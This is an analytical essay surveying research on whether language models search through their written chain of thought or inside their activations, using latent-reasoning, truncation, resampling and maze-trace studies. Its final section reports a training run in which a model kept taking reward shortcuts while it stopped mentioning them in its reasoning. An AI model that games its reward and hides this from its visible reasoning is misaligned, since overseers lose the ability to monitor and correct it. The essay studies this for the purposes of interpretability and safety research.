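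Some models can finish a forward pass without writing a token. Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, trained a small model to take its own final activations as the next input, with no sampling in between. On a task that required finding a path through a network of made-up facts, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a written chain of thought. One of these activation vectors can represent several possible next steps, so the model doesn't have to commit to one as it does when it writes a token. Each step is a complete forward pass, so a search over several steps takes more than one pass, even though nothing leaves the network until the end. Someone who holds the strict view therefore has to decide whether a search must stay within one pass or only within the network to count as internal, a choice that ordinary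 language models didn't require.

Choosing the network seems more natural, since Hubinger and colleagues were willing to consider recurrent networks. But some designs fall in between. Raschka describes a "full-bandwidth transformer" from August 2026 that samples a token as usual and combines it with the previous step's final activations to form the next input, so only part of its working state is readable text. On the strict view, a search that used both parts would have to count as partly internal.

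These designs change little for people who treat network, sampler and context as one system. A hidden vector and a written token are both states that the system passes to its next step, so the search is internal in either case. They can also easily explain the in-between design. But classifying both kinds of search as optimization leaves out the fact that people can check only the written one by reading it. That difference worries the safety experts in Kahn's report, who fear that other companies will extend the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

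Researchers who doubt that the definition settles such cases would ask for different measurements. Flint's test would be to overwrite the hidden state partway through the 30 rounds and see whether the model still arrives at "echinoderm". In Demski's terms, choosing among four given answers is selection, because trying one doesn't use up the others. For those who think optimization is a matter of degree, changing the number of rounds is a rough way to adjust it. Raschka notes that in the developers' tests of the HUGINN design, everyday sentence completion improved little beyond about eight rounds, while school mathematics and programming benefited from more. The model is eight layers deep with one round and 260 layers deep with 64 rounds, and no particular number of rounds marks the point where it becomes an optimizer.

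## Whether the written steps carry the search

A network that can search a little within a forward pass could also write out a search it doesn't need. On the view that network, sampler and context form one system, the search takes place in the sampling loop, but this is true only if the written candidates and judgements affect the model's final choice. Otherwise the text is a by-product, and any choosing happens in the activations. Researchers can investigate this by changing the text and seeing whether the final choice changes.

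### Changing the note about the 7

Deleting, altering or swapping a written judgement should change the model's choice if the text carries the search, and leave it unchanged otherwise. In the Game of 24 example, the character wrote "8×4−8 = 24, but no 7, so no" and went on to find 8×7−8×4. A researcher could stop the rollout after that note, replace "but no 7, so no" with "all used", and let the model continue. To average out the sampler's randomness, the researcher might run 100 rollouts with the original note and 100 with the false one. If the model then usually answers 8×4−8 after the false note and never after the original, its rejection of 8×4−8 depended on the written note.

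If the model still answers 8×7−8×4, the network may have found this answer before it wrote anything. It may also have compared the candidate with the prompt again, since both are still in the context. Or the character may write "wait, the 7 is missing" and correct the mistake. Flint's definition requires this kind of recovery, but someone who only counted final answers would take it as evidence that the text doesn't matter. Reading the altered rollouts would reveal a written correction, and forcing the model to answer straight after the edit would prevent one.

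A changed answer can mislead too, because a sentence that the model would never have written may simply confuse it. For this reason *LIFT* (2025), which concerns training models to rely on their written reasoning, also uses a measure that only removes text. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and reasoning steps $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the score of step $i$ is

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1,\dots,r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

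If the model gives 8×7−8×4 a probability of 0.9 after the whole chain, but only 0.3 when the chain stops before the first rejection, the score is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. The score covers step $i$ and everything after it, so it doesn't show which of those steps mattered. Removing text also removes positions at which the network can compute, so a separate test is needed to check whether meaningless text of the same length would have helped as much.

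### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried all of these changes on a chat model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. They cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer each time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.

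They also had a second model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, and let the first model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what percentage of the population own at least four. The answer is 7.2%. When the edited text changed 24% to 20%, the model followed the false step and calculated 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although the correct option was slightly closer to 6%.

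Lanham and colleagues replaced the chains with rows of dots to test whether extra tokens alone would help. The dots did not raise accuracy on any task. The full chains raised accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, so that gain must have come from their content. Rewording the chains made little difference, which suggests that their ordinary meaning mattered more than their exact phrasing. The result with dots may not hold for newer models, since Gemini 3 Pro answers multi-hop questions better when a list of irrelevant numbers follows them.

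A model's answer can depend on its written steps even when they barely improve accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, cutting the chain short changed the answer more often than on any other task except AQuA, yet writing the chain raised accuracy by only about one point. The chains in this study were too short to contain much searching, so the study provides little evidence about written rejections.

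*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses tasks whose intermediate steps are easier to check, such as tracking nested brackets. It corrupts individual steps, examines the hidden states at several depths, and looks for the point in the chain where a corruption has the greatest effect. If that point varies, an edit in the wrong place could make a model appear to ignore its written steps. The study includes only chains that ended in a correct answer, so it leaves out failed searches.

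### Drawing one sentence again

Reasoning models write much longer chains, with more opportunities to change course. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They picked ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model generate 100 continuations from just after it and 100 from just before it, where the model could write a different sentence. They kept the replacements that differed in meaning from the original and measured how much the distribution of final answers changed.

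This design avoids unnatural edits because the model writes every sentence itself. Both groups of continuations have the same context and activations up to the start of the chosen sentence. Only the sampler's draws differ, so the sampler works like the coin toss in a randomized trial. If the answers differ, the sampled text caused the difference. Extra room to write can't explain it, because neither group's length is restricted.

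Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. When researchers instead stop the model after each sentence and force an answer, as in the truncation test, calculations seem to matter most, because they bring the model closer to an answer it can state. But an earlier plan may already have made those calculations almost certain.

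One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. This is one too many, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The model's chance of ending with the right answer fell from its sixth sentence onward. It turned to rechecking in the twelfth sentence and started converting the number to decimal in the thirteenth, at which point the chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model identified the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic, and eventually explained the mistake.

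Bogdan and colleagues then blocked later positions from attending to one sentence at a time. Blocking attention to the decision to recheck had some of its largest effects on the sentences stating the conflict and explaining the error. The recheck is much like the rejection of 8×4−8, with one candidate, a second calculation and a comparison between them. But blocking attention hides both the words and whatever else the network computed at those positions, so this result alone can't show that the words carried the information.

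The resampling result shows that written steps can direct a search, but not how often they do. The researchers chose problems on which the model was unsure, and they analysed only the sentences before the point after which more than 98% of continuations agreed on an answer. They call the work preliminary and did not formally study how the model corrects errors. If a model can recover from a bad sentence by several routes, resampling that sentence will make it look unimportant.

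### A search through the wrong maze

An experiment with mazes gives the most awkward result for anyone who takes a written search at face value. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through grids of 30 by 30 cells. Some models learned from solutions alone. Others also learned from records of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising open cell first. It scores each cell $n$ by

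$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ estimates the number still to go. The records listed every cell that the algorithm opened or finished with, along with its costs. In a third version of the training data, the researchers shuffled the records, so that each maze came with its own solution but a search through some other maze.

The models trained on solutions alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the main type. Those trained on the right records solved 79.9%, and those trained on shuffled records solved 83.3%. Among models trained and tested on cave-like grids, those trained on shuffled records solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on the right records. The models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, so their written steps could not have carried the search.

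The extra text still helped. It gave the model more positions at which to compute, and the model may have learned something general about grids even from the wrong records. The model also runs at least one forward pass for each move in the solution, so it could do some of the computation while writing its answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

It also doesn't show that the models trained on the right records made no use of the records they wrote. The researchers changed the training data, and training on records that are always irrelevant wouldn't teach a model to use them. With the right records, 97.7% of correct solutions on the main type of maze followed a fully valid search. Valmeekam and colleagues count anything short of 100% as evidence against a reliable link, which seems too strict for records thousands of tokens long. The evidence against a reliable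 link is stronger on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. Only 16.2% of the solutions to the hardest group were correct, and barely half of those followed a valid search. Reinforcement learning weakened the link further on the cave-like grids, where accuracy rose to 89.1% while the share of correct solutions with valid searches fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

When the researchers shuffled only some of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of shuffled records grew. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) suggests that models may benefit from a consistent pattern in the training text, whether or not the pattern is meaningful. But the initial fall could also occur because the model has learned to use its records and becomes less accurate when some of them are false. Editing the records while a trained model is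 running would test more directly whether the model uses them.

### Repeated, skipped and invalid steps

Even when the text affects the choice, the search may be poor. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call a search systematic if it follows the rules of the problem, reaches a solution, and includes only steps that help to find solutions or rule out dead ends. They found that reasoning models broke all three conditions. In the Game of 24, models sometimes used a number twice. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model repeatedly tried 12+13−8+2 = 19 before it found 8×(13−12+2). In another transcript with the same numbers, the model alternated between two failed ideas about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens.

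Lu and colleagues calculate how such lapses add up. In a tree where each step offers two branches, suppose a model keeps both branches in view with probability $q$ at each decision. With $m$ solutions at depth $d$, its chance of reaching at least one is

$$1-\left(1-q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With $q = 0.9$ and 10 solutions, the model almost always succeeds at depth 5, but its chance of success falls to 77% at depth 20 and 15% at depth 40. The formula treats the solutions as independent, which they wouldn't be if they shared branches, but it explains how a careless search can look perfect on easy problems. When Lu and colleagues asked six models, including OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set with repeated items, all six missed a growing share as the number of orderings rose.

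A theorem in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) compares testing a different option each time with restarting each time and possibly repeating one. If one of $N$ options is right and each is equally likely to be, testing $j$ different options succeeds with probability $j/N$, and restarting can't do better. With 16 options and 8 tests, avoiding repeats gives a 50% chance of success, while drawing at random each time gives about 40%. After 16 tests, the figures are 100% and about 64%. The theorem assumes there is no reason to try one option before another, so the advantage matters less when the network already makes good options likely.

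Models have improved since Lu and colleagues' tests, but a newer study, *TsuGO* (2026), still found even the leading language models far behind KataGo, a Go program that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *TsuGO* converts models' free-form reasoning about Go problems into search trees. In these problems, a player has to find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. Stronger models proposed the right move earlier and spent more of their effort on productive branches.

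### One long chain or many short ones

A written search can do better or worse than many separate attempts, depending on the task. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained small models on Countdown and on hard sudokus. For each game, one model learned from written searches, including the dead ends, and searched in one long chain. Another learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts, succeeding if at least one was right. With the same amount of computation, the long chain did worse on Countdown and better on Sudoku.

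In this version of Countdown, four numbers allow 1,152 search paths, so finding a particular path takes about 10 bits of selection. The model that made separate attempts needed fewer than ten for most of the problems it could solve. Choosing among fewer than ten attempts provides at most about 3.3 bits, so most of the selection came from training, which had shaped what the network proposed. The model trained on written searches tended to repeat the inefficiencies of the program that produced them. Sudoku has far more possible paths, which may be why revising a partial answer worked better there than starting again.

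Qin and colleagues then shortened the written searches by leaving out one step, guessing that the network could compute it without writing it out. The model trained on these shorter records did about as well on Countdown as the one that made separate attempts. The equivalent in the Game of 24 would be recognizing that 8 and 3 can make 24 without writing out every way to combine them. A search can therefore take place partly in the text and partly in the activations, and training can change how it is divided between them.

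### Whether a search has to be systematic

The 2019 definition allows for defective searches, so none of these faults disqualifies a written search. Many standard search methods also move at random and revisit options. A model that tries 12+13−8+2 several times before finding the answer is still searching, though inefficiently. The model that repeated itself until it ran out of tokens had stopped making progress, but it too had earlier compared several candidates with the target.

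*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines search as a process in which both the next step and the time to stop depend on the intermediate results, which is a more useful requirement than being systematic. A chain of thought can meet this requirement even if it wanders, but not if it always runs through the same five steps. The shuffled maze records don't qualify as searches of the maze, because nothing in them depends on whether a path has reached the goal. Best-of-15 sampling doesn't qualify either, because no attempt depends on the others, though the 2019 definition would count it as search if the code that selects among the attempts is part of the system.

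The intervention test checks for this same dependence. The note "but no 7" is an intermediate result of the search only if changing it sometimes alters what the loop tries next or when it stops, however orderly the text looks. A disorderly text can still carry the search if changing its notes alters the next step.

### A penalty on mentioning shortcuts

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run that discouraged a model from writing down part of its reasoning. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During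 training, the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

Signs of shortcuts rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, a model that took 100 at the start would have taken 126 at the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The model evidently didn't need to mention a shortcut to take it, and it kept taking shortcuts after training removed many of the mentions.

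This doesn't establish that the network made the choice within a single pass. A shortcut in the Game of 24 would be to answer 8×4−8, hoping the checking program doesn't count the numbers. A penalty could stop the character from writing "the checker may not notice the missing 7" but not from writing 8×4−8, calculating 24 and stopping. The text would still contain the candidate and its value, and only the stated reason for accepting it would be gone. The model could also have learned a habit of taking shortcuts, in which case there may have been no search either in the text or within a pass.

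The figures also compare a model before and after further training. The early version may have relied on its written mentions of shortcuts even if the later version didn't need them. A researcher could test this by deleting a mention partway through one of the early version's rollouts and checking whether the model still takes the shortcut. For the later version, the researcher could resample the sentences just before the model takes a shortcut it hasn't mentioned. If changing some of those sentences changes how often the model takes the shortcut, the text still affects the choice, even though it never mentions the shortcut.
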